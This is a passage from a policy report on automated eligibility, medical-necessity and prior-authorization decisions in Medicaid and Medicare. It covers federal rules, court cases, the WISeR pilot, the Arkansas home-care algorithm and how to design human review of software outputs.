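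The rule does not mention software, so a state that runs a vendor's program inside its own system can argue that it has delegated nothing, because the agency still issues the decision. The rule also does not require a merit employee to look at each file, and many states let their systems complete automatic renewals without one. It does not define how much a worker has to do before a decision counts as the worker's own, so someone who accepts the software's proposals all day without opening a file might technically satisfy the rule.

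Under 431.10, the agency is responsible if a vendor's program wrongly ends someone's coverage, and it cannot avoid that responsibility by saying the vendor made the decision.

### The boundary in food assistance

The clearest worked examples come from another program, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households buy food. SNAP also reserves certain decisions for merit staff. *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a memo from the US Department of Agriculture's Food and Nutrition Service, which oversees the program, describes what individual states had automated.

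| State | What the software does | What a merit worker does |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Fills in certain recertification applications and flags mismatches with the existing record | Reviews the case and recertifies the household |
| Georgia | Takes reports of a new address or household member by phone or chat | Makes the updates that need discretion |
| Illinois and New Mexico | Processes a periodic report when the household reports no change | Handles incomplete reports and reported changes |
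| Kentucky | Takes a no-change report by phone, with a spoken signature, and processes it | Handles incomplete reports and reported changes |
| Texas | Compares death records with the eligibility system and sends a notice of adverse action after a perfect match | No step listed before the notice goes out |

Georgia's recertification bot prepares the case but does not certify it. It works only when the applicant has sent electronic documents for everything reported, so the worker can check the entries against them.

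The bots that handle no-change reports go further, because they continue benefits without a worker's involvement. This is safe only if the household's report is accurate. A household that should have reported a raise can be overpaid, and one whose income has fallen may receive too little, because a no-change report leaves the benefit the same.

Texas's bot starts an adverse action, a step that most proposals for AI in benefits reserve for people. The Service accepted it as automation that a state must report but need not get approved in advance. The bot acts only on a perfect match with a death record, and only for one-person households, so nobody else in the home loses food benefits. But death records are sometimes wrong, and a living person who is listed as dead has to open the letter, understand it and object in time.

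The Service evidently cared more about whether software exercises judgment than about whether the result is good or bad for the household. It defines these bots as software that follows "rule-based, non-discretionary logic" and compares them to the eligibility systems states already had. A state must notify the Service when it adopts them. It must get approval before adopting AI (systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions) or any other advanced automation outside the listed examples. A state may therefore let a fixed rule trigger an adverse notice after notifying the Service, but it needs permission to use an AI model that only recommends approvals.

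In its request for permission, the state must show how it will reduce bias and explain the likely effects on access to the program, on the work of merit staff, and on security and privacy. It must also describe how it will track accuracy and how it will audit the software's individual actions when somebody appeals. A vendor that cannot reconstruct why its model treated a household as it did would have trouble supporting those audits.

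The Service was also wary of software that flags records for review beyond the standard requirements. Although a flag is not an eligibility decision, it determines which households face extra questions, and a household that fails to answer them can lose its benefits.

Medicaid agencies can use the memo as a model, but it does not bind them. Even for food assistance, a state should ask its regional office whether the February 2025 text still applies before relying on it. The Service listed chatbots and voice agents among the tools that need only notification, but a state that wants to replace a scripted chatbot with a generative one should also ask whether notification is enough.

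### Letting software approve but not deny

Rules for automated eligibility often let software approve a case but require a person to make any denial. A household that is wrongly denied, possibly in the middle of treatment, has to notice the mistake and contest it. A wrong approval costs public money, but that cost is spread across many people, and the state can correct the mistake at the next renewal. Automating only approvals would also save a lot of work if data matching can verify as many members as state officials expect.

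The Tiger Team tells states to use their contracts to prohibit fully automated denials and disenrollments, and to have a trained caseworker make the final determination before any adverse action. The caseworker needs access to the underlying information and the power to override the software. When data are missing or contradictory, the system should pause, ask for clarification or pass the case to a person, and should "never default to denial". If wage data are 60 days old, for instance, the system marks the case as uncertain and leaves coverage unchanged until someone reviews the file.

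The group also sketches how to sort cases by the software's confidence that a person is eligible, using illustrative thresholds. At 95% or above, a case goes to streamlined approval. From 80% to 94%, a human reviewer confirms it, and below 80% the agency asks for more information. If the scores were accurate, no more than 5% of the streamlined approvals would be wrong. A state can only check the accuracy of a vendor's scores by comparing them with cases that its own workers have decided.

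Parts of the guide are weaker than its ban on automated denials. One passage calls for human review of "potential low-confidence denials", and another would stop automated adverse actions when uncertainty passes a set threshold. A vendor could read either one as permission to automate denials that its software rates as high-confidence. A state that wants the full ban should write it into the contract in its own words.

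The guides record what a group of interested organisations could agree on after several rounds of voting. Centene, a large Medicaid insurer, helped chair the group, and UiPath, which sells automation software, is listed among those that took an interest or took part. It is encouraging that such a group endorsed a ban on automated denials, but the guides contain no measurements of how the ban works in practice.

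Approve-only automation also has drawbacks. KFF's *The Medical Frailty Exemption from Medicaid Work Requirements* notes that states may face audits and financial penalties if they exempt people too freely from the work requirement. To avoid them, a state may set the approval cutoff very high, which sends more people into the queue for human review.

Who ends up in the queue matters too. Someone with one employer and steady wages will pass an automated check easily, but someone who cleans houses for cash or looks after a disabled brother probably won't. The software has not denied either of them, but the second person has to find documents, take time off and wait. For new applications, the Tiger Team proposes a test that would catch some of these unequal burdens. Testers create fictional applicants with the same income, household and eligibility facts, vary only characteristics such as language,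 age or disability, and compare the extra steps and delays each applicant meets. A state could run the same test on renewals.

The larger problem is that coverage can end without anyone deciding that the person is ineligible. Suppose a state's software approves 70,000 of 100,000 renewals, and the other 30,000 people get a form. If 10,000 of them never send it back, the system closes their cases at the deadline, and the state could still truthfully report that its AI had denied no one.

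Paperwork and administrative barriers account for a large part of the coverage losses that the government expects. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) projects that 15% of enrollees will lose coverage under the work requirement, 9% for failing to meet it and 6% because of paperwork or administrative barriers. Six percent of the roughly 20 million people in the expansion group would be 1.2 million.

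So a ban on automated denials should also cover automatically closing cases because no one replied. If a worker spent ten minutes on each of the 10,000 hypothetical cases, looking for returned mail, recent wages or a document filed under the wrong name, this would take about 1,700 hours, a little less than one person's working year. That seems a reasonable amount of work when 10,000 people could lose health coverage.

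The pause has to end eventually, because some members who don't respond have moved away or found other insurance, and the 2025 law requires states to remove people who do not comply with the work requirement. Before closing a case, a worker can at least confirm that the agency tried to reach the person in more than one way and that nothing in its own files shows she is eligible.

### Work requirements and the "medically frail"

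Navigation help is hardest to separate from eligibility decisions under the work requirement, because a public agency has to make decisions that depend on medical facts, and the rules were still changing in autumn 2026.

CMS (2026) set out the procedure in an interim rule published on June 3. The state first checks its data for evidence that a person works, studies or volunteers enough, or that the requirement does not apply. If it cannot verify this, it sends a notice of noncompliance, and the person has 30 calendar days to respond. Someone who cannot show compliance or an exemption loses coverage or is denied it, but can apply again at any time.

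Software can handle much of this, because wage records can often confirm the 80 hours. The exemption for people who are "medically frail" is less suited to software. The law's list of qualifying conditions includes blindness and disabling mental disorders. CMS also required people with a qualifying condition to show that it significantly impaired their ability to meet the work requirement, according to the Associated Press report *Judge blocks Trump administration's Medicaid rule forcing sick recipients to prove frailty* (ABC News, 2026).

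Earlier informal guidance had led states to expect that they could exempt people with qualifying conditions without assessing each person, according to KFF's *States Sue CMS Over Medicaid Work Requirements Rule*. Under the June rule, states still had to develop lists of conditions. But *CMS Constricts Medicaid's Definition of Medical Frailty for Work Requirement Exemptions* (2026), from the law firm Hooper Lundy, explains that they could not exempt everyone with a listed condition and had to evaluate each individual.

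That made automation much harder. In March 2026, 32 states planned to use claims data to verify frailty, according to KFF. Claims data can include a code for diabetes, but the code does not show whether diabetes prevents the person from working 80 hours a month. Jennifer Strohecker, Utah's former Medicaid director, has also noted, according to KFF Health News, that people with diabetes may be healthy and functional as long as they have insulin, and that this may change if they fail to meet the work requirement. An impairment test based only on their current health would miss that risk.

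### The lawsuit

Twenty-five states and the District of Columbia sued on June 29. A month later Richard Stearns, a federal judge in Boston, refused to block the disputed parts of the rule while the case continued, because the states had not shown that they were likely to suffer irreparable harm (Becker's *Federal judge denies 25 states' bid to block Medicaid work rules*). On October 29 he struck down the impairment test. This time he accepted that the states faced irreparable harm from "costly and intensive alterations to their eligibility verification systems". According to Law360's *Judge Rejects Extra Hurdle For Medicaid Frailty Exemption*, he ruled that Congress had not left it to the executive to decide who is too frail to meet the work requirement.

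The states won only in part. ABC News reported that Stearns upheld two rules. States must reject proof of frailty when the diagnosis is more than a year old, and members may self-attest (state for themselves that they qualify) only once in each continuous period of enrollment. CMS could still appeal, according to *Judge strikes down CMS 'medical frailty' policy for Medicaid work requirements* (Parduhn, 2026). A state that did not join the lawsuit should get legal advice on whether the ruling covers it before changing its system.

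If the ruling holds, it will simplify verification and probably reduce the number of people who lose coverage over paperwork, according to KFF's *Court Decision Eases Burden of Proof to Qualify for Medical Frailty Exclusion* (2026). In many cases, a recent claim with the right code could then be sufficient proof, and software could approve those cases.

The exemption still requires judgment. Congress exempted people with "serious or complex" conditions, and somebody has to decide whether moderate asthma is serious. A state can decide this once, by putting the code on its list or leaving it off, or it can let eligibility workers decide. Writing the list is a policy decision. A vendor can propose codes, and physicians should advise on them, but 431.10 requires the agency's own officials to adopt the list.

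Because the one-year limit is easy to program, it needs care. Someone with a lifelong illness who has not seen a doctor recently may have to prove again that she has it. When a program finds a code that is out of date, it should send the case to a worker, who can ask for newer evidence while there is still time, rather than treat the person as if the search had found nothing.

States also differ in how they identify people as medically frail. KFF Health News reported that people in Arkansas indicate on the application that they are disabled, blind or need help with daily activities, and that the state counts about 6% of the roughly 221,000 people in its expansion program as medically frail. West Virginia accepts the applicant's own report, while North Dakota asks for more proof. A tool built for West Virginia could just record the applicant's answer, but in North Dakota it would need to collect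 evidence and pass it to someone able to evaluate it.

### The health plan's part

Health plans have much of the evidence on frailty. *The Medical Frailty Exemption*, an article in 80 Million's Medicaid newsletter, includes a plan's review of the services a member uses and information from its care managers among the sources a state can draw on. If nobody finds the evidence in data, the member has to prove her frailty herself, and experience suggests that many people will fail.

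But the 2025 law bars states from using Medicaid managed care plans, or contractors with financial ties to them, to determine whether people comply with the work requirement. The interim rule also addresses this conflict of interest, while allowing states to delegate certain other functions to plans. A plan can phone its members, explain the exemption, help with the form and send the agency its records. It should not tell a member that she is exempt. Its software also should not send the agency a finding of "frail" that the agency's system accepts automatically, because the plan would then have made the determination, even if the contract used another term for it.

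A plan's financial interest can also affect whom it helps. Because Medicaid pays a plan per member, the plan gains most when the members who keep their coverage cost little to treat. If it focused on helping those members and left the sickest to manage alone, it would affect who keeps coverage without deciding any cases. The agency could watch for this by asking each plan which members it contacted about the exemption and which of them got it.

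### The delay to June 30, 2027

States have until December 11 to decide whether to take the grace period CMS offered in November, according to Inquisitr's *CMS lets states delay Medicaid coverage losses over work rule* (2026), which cites Politico. The Medicaid work requirement still begins on January 1. States that take the grace period must check whether people comply or qualify for an exclusion, but they will not deny or end coverage for otherwise eligible people solely for not meeting the requirement. Other states can start removing people from coverage in January.

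Landi (2026), in *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*, describes the delay as a chance for states to test and improve their eligibility systems. In a June 1 release, CMS announced $200 million in grants for state systems and administration, and more than $600 million in promised support from technology vendors.

A state could use the six months to find out how often its software is wrong while the mistakes are still harmless. It would have the system list the people it would have removed, then have eligibility workers investigate a random sample of them, by phone if necessary, to see how many had worked enough or qualified for an exemption. It should also sample the people the system approved, since wrong approvals rarely produce complaints. The results would somewhat overstate the error rate if members ignored notices that carried no penalty,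 but getting this estimate early would still be much better than learning the error rate in July from people who had lost their coverage.

### The woman's exemption

The hypothetical renewal call broke off after a nurse had taken over, with the form still unfinished. The woman's exemption is complicated because she has a symptom but no diagnosis.

Under CMS's original test, she would have had good evidence that her health kept her from working but none of a qualifying condition. If the October ruling applies in her state, she no longer has to show that her health keeps her from working, but she still has to prove a qualifying condition, and she can't. Her breathlessness isn't enough, because it might come from heart disease, which would probably make her medically frail, or from something that clears up in two weeks. She needs a doctor's diagnosis for her coverage as well as her health.

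The voice agent may tell her that some people with health problems are exempt and that a person will help her apply. It must not tell her whether she is exempt. If it recorded "not working", found no diagnosis in her claims and read her the rules on volunteering, it would in effect be telling her that she isn't. The eligibility file should also include her own words, because "unemployed" would give the worker no reason to look for an exemption.

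A navigator at the plan can then help her with the exemption form and ask the doctor's office for what the agency needs, including the date of the diagnosis. The doctor describes her condition and leaves the eligibility worker to decide whether it meets the legal definition. If the plan's case manager has visited her and seen that she can't climb the stairs, the notes from that visit can also go to the agency as evidence.

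The 30-day deadline may be the biggest danger. If the state sends a notice of noncompliance and her first appointment with a lung specialist is five weeks away, the deadline will pass before she has a diagnosis. She may be able to attest to the exemption herself. News From The States reported that enrollees can do so through 2027, but the rule still directs states to look for other evidence, and it is unclear how the two interact. Because self-attestations are limited, a navigator should explain that she may not be able to self-attest again at her next renewal.

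The agency's software should treat the empty claims search as missing data and pass her case to an eligibility worker, who can see that an appointment is pending. If she lived in a state that had taken the delay, she would not lose coverage over the work requirement before July 2027, even without an exemption. She would still have to finish the rest of the renewal, and an unanswered question about her household could end her coverage. The plan should assign one named navigator to watch both deadlines, since the nurse, the doctor and the eligibility worker will each see only part of her case.

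## Deciding whether a service is medically necessary

The woman in the invented case would not get help at home just by keeping her coverage. Her health plan pays for a service only if it accepts that she needs it, and someone has to judge her need separately for each service.

The judgment is clinical because it depends on what is wrong with her and what she can still do. It is also financial, because her plan receives a fixed monthly payment and keeps whatever it doesn't spend on her care. Ten hours of help a week, at a hypothetical $25 an hour, would cost the plan $13,000 a year. Providers often have the opposite incentive, because under fee-for-service payment (a separate fee for each service) they earn more by delivering more.

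Neither the federal Medicaid statute nor its regulations define medical necessity, according to MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026). MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, uses the term for care that is reasonable and needed to diagnose, treat or prevent an illness or injury, and that fits within a covered benefit. Two competent nurses could apply that definition to the same woman and disagree, one arriving at eight hours a week and the other at fifteen.

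### A case manager with three jobs

Suppose the woman's case manager is a nurse employed by the plan that will pay for her care. The nurse visits to help her explain what she can't do and to assess how much help she needs. The nurse might encourage her to describe her worst day, but needs to hear about a typical day to assess her. The nurse may also know that a manager is watching the average number of hours.

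This overlap exists on a large scale. UnitedHealth is defending a lawsuit over how its private Medicare plans ended coverage of nursing-home care. The company told the court that thousands of employees had taken part in decisions to issue notices ending coverage, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). These employees included medical directors and care coordinators, whose job is close to case management.

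A plan can reduce the conflict without hiring anyone. Before seeing the software's figure, the nurse can write down how many hours the woman needs, and the plan can leave approved hours out of the nurse's performance review. The nurse should also explain to the woman who she works for. Someone who thinks the nurse is just a friendly visitor may say "I get by" out of pride, without realising that it could reduce her hours.

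### Prior authorization, step by step

The table follows a request through prior authorization, using MACPAC's account of where payers and providers use software.

| Step | What the software may do | Its part |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician orders a service | Predicts which care setting will suit the patient | Suggests |
| The provider's office finds out whether it needs approval | Searches the payer's rules | Checks |
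| The office sends the request | Pulls facts from the medical record and writes the request | Drafts |
| The payer sorts incoming requests | Extracts key facts, flags possible errors or fraud, picks a reviewer | Checks |
| The payer compares the request with its clinical criteria | Approves requests that meet them and refers the rest | Approves |
| A reviewer considers a referred request | Presents the case, sometimes with a recommendation | May propose denial |
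| The payer sends its decision | Writes the approval notice or the reasons for a denial | Drafts |
| The provider appeals | Retrieves documents for the provider, or summarises reviewers' notes for the payer | Drafts |

Some denials are for administrative reasons, such as an out-of-network provider or an incomplete request. Medical necessity is considered when the payer applies its clinical criteria and when a reviewer takes over.

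Software that can only approve requests or refer them to a reviewer still influences denials, because the reviewer knows that the software didn't approve the referred requests. If the software also drafts the reasons for a denial, the reviewer can deny the request with one click but has to discard the draft to approve it. A payer can avoid this by having the software draft reasons only after the reviewer has decided.

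### Why payers automate

Payers have good reasons to automate much of this. MACPAC cites an orthopedic surgery case study in which generative AI cut the time to draft a request from one or two hours to ten minutes. UnitedHealth Group reports that some automated systems approve requests in a median of 29 seconds. A federal rule taking effect in 2026 and 2027 gives Medicaid managed care plans up to seven days for a standard decision, so a patient in pain could gain a lot from a quick approval.

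Automation can also make decisions more consistent, since a fixed rule produces the same result for identical requests. It can prevent pointless requests by notifying a doctor's office that a scan doesn't need approval or that a document is missing. Reviewers then have more time for the hard cases. One plan told MACPAC that it might struggle to meet decision deadlines without further automation.

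Prior authorization also has a reasonable purpose. Estimates of wasteful health spending in the United States run from $600 billion to more than $1.9 trillion a year, and some studies have found that prior authorization lowers costs without reducing quality. In *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden*, Yaver (2026) strongly criticises the expansion of prior authorization in Medicare but recognises the argument that fee-for-service payment can encourage doctors to order too much.

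Payers can get most of these benefits without letting software deny anything, because the time savings come from faster approvals and better requests.

### MACPAC's findings

For its June 2026 report, MACPAC reviewed laws and research and interviewed states, health plans, software vendors, and representatives of providers and patients. Every state and plan it interviewed used some automation in prior authorization, most often fixed rules based on clinical criteria. Some let software approve requests without human review. The states and plans consistently reported that their tools did not deny requests on medical grounds. One state's system did issue administrative denials automatically, but it gave the provider the reason and an invitation to submit a new request.

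These are the payers' own descriptions of their systems, and regulators have few ways of checking them. No federal rule requires states to ask plans whether they automate prior authorization. None of the states had developed measures of how well the automated tools performed, and interviewees said a state might notice automation only if denial rates changed visibly. One patient advocate described finding a coding error in a state's algorithm that had denied care to many people.

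MACPAC also did not study how payers use automation to write their clinical criteria, which matters because a plan could tighten its criteria and still have a clinician sign every denial.

All 17 commissioners voted for four recommendations:

1. CMS should issue guidance that a person with appropriate expertise must review and authorize every medical-necessity denial in managed care, including partial denials, and that software alone may not deny.
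2. CMS should amend its regulations to require a person with such expertise to make these decisions in fee-for-service Medicaid too.
3. CMS should explain how states can use their existing reviews and annual reports to oversee plans' automation.
4. States should change their contracts so that plans have to disclose the automation they use, including how they test and oversee it.

The fourth is the most urgent for a state whose plans already use these tools, and the state can adopt it without waiting for CMS.

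### Who may deny a service

The first recommendation is based on 42 CFR 438.210(b)(3), which covers Medicaid managed care. It requires that any decision to deny a request "be made by an individual who has appropriate expertise" in the member's medical, behavioral health or long-term care needs. The same applies when a plan authorizes less than the provider requested, so approving six of fifteen requested hours of home care counts as an adverse decision. The expertise must also fit the need, so a surgeon may not be qualified to judge how much help someone needs with washing.

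"Individual" suggests a human being, but this rule, like the eligibility rule, doesn't mention software or define how much the person has to do. MACPAC's wording, "review and authorize", would make clear that a person must be involved, but a payer might read it as permission to have software assess the case and a person approve the result, so the guidance should describe what the person has to examine.

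Fee-for-service Medicaid, in which the state pays providers directly, has no equivalent rule. Under 42 CFR 440.230, an agency may limit services on grounds such as medical necessity, but the regulation does not require an expert to make each denial. The fee-for-service programs that told MACPAC they used automation also said clinicians reviewed adverse decisions. MACPAC could not tell whether every state does this.

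Medicare Advantage, the private-plan version of Medicare, has more detailed rules. Only a person with relevant medical expertise may deny a service as not medically necessary. CMS guidance from 2024 lets plans use algorithms to help make decisions, as long as each decision is based on the individual patient's history, the physician's recommendations or clinical notes. A plan may not deny coverage based on a prediction alone, or use AI to change its coverage criteria over time.

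Seven states had passed their own laws on automation in prior authorization by December 2025. Indiana's mainly requires plans to publish their requirements and denial statistics. The others deal with who decides, as MACPAC summarises them:

| State | Who must be involved | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 1120) | A licensed, competent clinician makes all final approvals and denials | Software must use the patient's own clinical information and must not discriminate |
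| Arizona | A licensed provider reviews each denial individually | Insurers may not use AI to deny requests |
| Maryland | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial | Payers must review its accuracy every quarter |
| Nebraska | A physician or clinical peer makes every adverse decision | Reviewing companies must disclose whether they use AI |
| Texas | Only human reviewers may deny on medical necessity | The insurance commissioner may audit the software |
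| Illinois | A clinical peer reviews appeals of automated denials | Automated denials must use objective, evidence-based criteria |

Plans should read the statutes before relying on MACPAC's summaries of them. MACPAC's main text counts Illinois among six states that require human review of every adverse decision, but its summary of the Illinois law mentions a clinician only on appeal. Its summary of SB 1120, taken literally, describes a ban on automated approvals as well as denials. These states passed their laws under their authority over commercial insurance, so a Medicaid plan has to find out whether its state's law covers it.

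The laws in California, Illinois and Texas cover fixed-rule algorithms as well as AI, while those in Arizona, Maryland and Nebraska cover only AI. A program that denies every request with a certain code might therefore fall outside Arizona's law, even though it would refuse the patient the same care.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare used to require prior authorization for only a short list of services. On January 1, 2026, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model added more than a dozen procedures, including epidural steroid injections, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that technology companies run the reviews and receive a percentage of the savings attributed to them. A human clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case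 if the patient wins on appeal.

The second safeguard only works if patients appeal, and in Medicare Advantage few do. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, reports that plans denied 3.2 million requests in 2023 and that patients or providers appealed about 12% of the denials. More than 80% of those appeals succeeded. People probably appeal their strongest cases, so we can't infer much from the success rate about the other 2.8 million or so denials. But a company paid for savings would lose little if only about 12% of its wrongful denials were appealed.

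It is unclear who makes the decisions in WISeR. CMS's notice, quoted in the Senate text reproduced in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), assigned the reviews to "third party entities leveraging enhanced technologies". In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded that the launch document "effectively transfers decision-making authority" on certain claims to these companies. But an unnamed engineer quoted in Think Global Health's *AI Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* claimed that CMS employees make the final decisions and that the AI differs little from older text-analysis software. The head of Humata Health, Oklahoma's contractor, also suggested that CMS had authority over denials. Patients will struggle to get an explanation if the company and the agency can each say the other is responsible.

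The pilot started badly. In February CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter. Some had waited as long as 23 days, though the company was supposed to issue initial decisions within three. In Washington, CMS also questioned denial patterns and cited complaints about blank or incomplete letters. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog, and Arizona's contractor said its technical problems had not affected clinical review.

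*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) introduces about 1,000 pages of records and describes widespread delays and denials, along with reports of patient harm. Hanson points out that CMS's letters to the contractors do not establish that patients lost necessary care. The evidence of delay is stronger. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks.

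Denial and appeal figures would be more useful than further letters. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) asked CMS what share of requests had been refused, how many refusals were appealed and how often the appeals succeeded. The pilot is due to run through 2031, but the stopgap law funding it expires on December 11, and a House committee has approved a bill that would bar its funding.

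### What a signature on a denial is worth

Most of these rules rely on a qualified person to catch the software's mistakes, but evidence from Medicare Advantage gives some reason to doubt that this person's signature is enough.

A US Senate subcommittee investigated denials of post-acute care, such as a nursing home stay after leaving hospital. According to MACPAC, the subcommittee found that one insurer's denial rate rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022 as the insurer introduced automation. The Minnesota court says UnitedHealth's denial rate more than doubled after it began using naviHealth, a care-management company it now owns, and a program called nH Predict. The requirement that humans make the decisions did not prevent the rise.

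The figures don't prove that automation caused the increase, though. UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict in July 2019, so the program was already in place when the rate was 10.9%, and something else must have changed by 2022. A higher denial rate also doesn't show how many denials were wrong. According to MACPAC, no study has compared wrongful denials with and without automation.

The lawsuit may eventually produce better evidence. Potter, who is critical of insurers, describes nH Predict as a program that compares a patient with about six million earlier patients and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old with a broken leg and ankle, received about 19 days of covered rehabilitation in 2022. Lokken's family disagreed with the decision to stop coverage and paid for nearly a year of care, until Lokken died.

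The nH Predict complaint alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. We can learn almost nothing from those appeals about the other 9,980 denials, so the 90% figure can't be used as nH Predict's error rate, although people often quote it that way.

According to Potter, internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 goal of keeping stays within 1% of the program's projection, and employees who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If that account is right, a coordinator might technically have been allowed to disagree with the program but could hardly have done so often.

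UnitedHealth disputes that it uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions, and the court has not decided whether it does. The surviving claims concern the company's promise, in its documents for members, that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The plaintiffs say that software made them instead. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how the program works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians, how the company evaluated and paid the relevant staff, and what its internal AI Review Board did. The company does not have to produce the source code or the medical guidelines behind the program.

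The plaintiffs also argue, in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), that members overpaid for their insurance because they would not have paid as much had they known that software would replace the promised human review. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which generally bars damages claims that challenge prices filed with a regulator. In its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of September 1, the court let the company amend its answer. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to ask to represent all affected members and set a trial-ready date of about December 6, 2027. Both dates may have moved, because in September the court asked the parties to propose new ones.

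A reviewer's signature on a medical necessity decision is meaningful if the reviewer could realistically have decided differently. Reviewers need the patient's records, enough time to read them, and freedom to disagree without being punished. A lawsuit against Cigna alleges that its doctors denied claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, their signatures show that a licensed doctor was involved, but not that anyone reviewed the patients' records.

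### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

Arkansas shows what can happen when staff have no power to disagree with an algorithm. *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (Colin Lecher, The Verge, 2018) describes a Medicaid program in the state that pays aides to help people with disabilities at home. Nurses used to visit each person and decide how many hours of help to allow. In 2016 the state kept the visits but began using an algorithm to set the hours. The algorithm used about 60 items from the assessment to sort people into groups, each with a set number of hours.

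Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had been getting 56 hours of care a week. Under the algorithm, this fell to 32, though she still needed help to get out of bed, use the toilet and bathe. The assessor could not properly explain the new figure or change it.

To justify the change, the state made the serious argument that nurses' discretion had led to inconsistent decisions. But the vendor had installed a version that failed to account for diabetes, and a separate coding error for cerebral palsy gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. In another case, an assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person's foot had been amputated. A nurse with discretion would have ignored that absurd answer and based the decision on the person's actual condition.

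These mistakes emerged when Legal Aid lawyers challenged the system in court. A coding error affects more people than one overly strict nurse does, because the algorithm applies it consistently to everyone with the same condition. Consistency is a good reason to show assessors the algorithm's recommendations, but they must be able to depart from them.

### Fifteen hours or six

Suppose the woman in our example lives in a state that covers home care for people in her position. The case manager visits and concludes that she needs fifteen hours a week of help with washing, cooking and shopping. The plan's software finds no diagnosis in her claims and recommends six hours.

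Six hours is less than the request, so under 438.210(b)(3) the plan can't approve it automatically, and someone with expertise in home-care needs has to decide. If her state runs home care as fee-for-service, no equivalent federal rule applies, so the state should put the same requirement in its own procedures and its contract with the reviewing company.

The reviewer should read the case manager's notes and, if they are unclear, phone the case manager or the woman. Finding nothing in the claims search doesn't show that she can stand in a shower. The reviewer could approve fifteen hours for two months and reassess after the woman has seen the lung specialist.

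The reviewer might still conclude that six hours is enough, perhaps because a daughter does the shopping and cooking. That would be a proper reason, and the case manager could check it with the daughter. But if the reviewer can't name the tasks the woman can manage without an aide, the plan has no good reason to take away the other nine hours.

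## Choosing the form of human review and staffing it

A reviewer might spend half an hour on one home care request, reading the notes and phoning the case manager. An agency with thousands of renewals a month can't do that for every output, so someone has to decide which outputs a person checks, when they check them, and how many reviewers to hire. A contract that promises only "human review" doesn't specify any of this.

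### Forms of review

| Form | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each output before it takes effect | Mistakes that show when the reviewer compares the output with the file | Mistakes in evidence the reviewer can't check, and plain ones if the reviewer is rushed or trusts the tool |
| The tool approves favorable cases alone and people take the rest | Wrongly proposed denials | Wrong approvals |
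| The tool escalates uncertain cases | Missing or conflicting data | Mistakes the tool makes with confidence |
| People audit a sample afterwards | Recurring mistakes, including those in cases nobody reviewed | Most individual mistakes, and all harm already done |
| People watch only totals | Sudden changes across the caseload | Steady mistakes, and mistakes confined to a small group |

How much safety an organisation gains by having staff approve every output depends on what those reviewers do. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses "quasi-automation", in which a person makes the final decision but mostly follows the system's recommendation. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to treat the system as if it ran on its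 own.

When a tool approves cases without human review, nobody sees the wrong approvals. States have good reason to look for them because, according to Stanford Health Policy, Medicaid programs with an eligibility error rate above 3% will face financial penalties from 2029, and that rate counts only ineligible people who stay enrolled.

Escalation works only if the tool can detect cases it can't handle reliably. The EDPS lists this among organisations' mistaken assumptions, since a system may continue despite high uncertainty if nobody built in a way to hand over the case. The tool could easily fail to escalate the case of the woman who is short of breath, because her empty claims search doesn't conflict with "no exemption" and the software may report that result with high confidence.

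Escalation can also leave people reviewing nearly everything. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools on 2,000 text messages from Medicaid patients in Virginia, Washington and Ohio. Three physicians judged each message, and 8.2% of the messages described a hazard. Two arrangements that sent flagged messages to clinicians met the study's safety target. Per 1,000 messages, one missed 12 hazards and raised 729 alerts, while the other missed 5 and raised 878. Only about one alert in ten was for a real hazard, and clinicians would have skipped just 12% to 27% of the messages. None of the tools, which included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, was accurate enough to sort the messages without a clinician, though stronger models have come out since.

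An audit comes too late for most of the people whose cases went wrong, but it can find a fault that reviewers miss because they see one case at a time. Totals can also reveal such a fault if someone breaks them down. When a program keeps making the same mistake, as Arkansas's home-care algorithm did with cerebral palsy, staff with enough authority should fix the program instead of leaving front-line workers to correct each case, as *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) argues.

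An overall accuracy figure can hide such a fault. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) had 46 models sort 150 synthetic accounts of refugees' needs. Several models agreed with the experts about as closely as experienced human coders do, but the models differed in how well they recognised fears for physical safety and reports of discrimination. An agency that tracks one accuracy figure for its whole caseload could miss such a failure for years.

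Most services therefore need more than one form of review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least three layers of oversight: people who can stop or correct a single output, people who watch the system over time and can have it retrained or redesigned, and compliance staff who enforce the rules and contracts.

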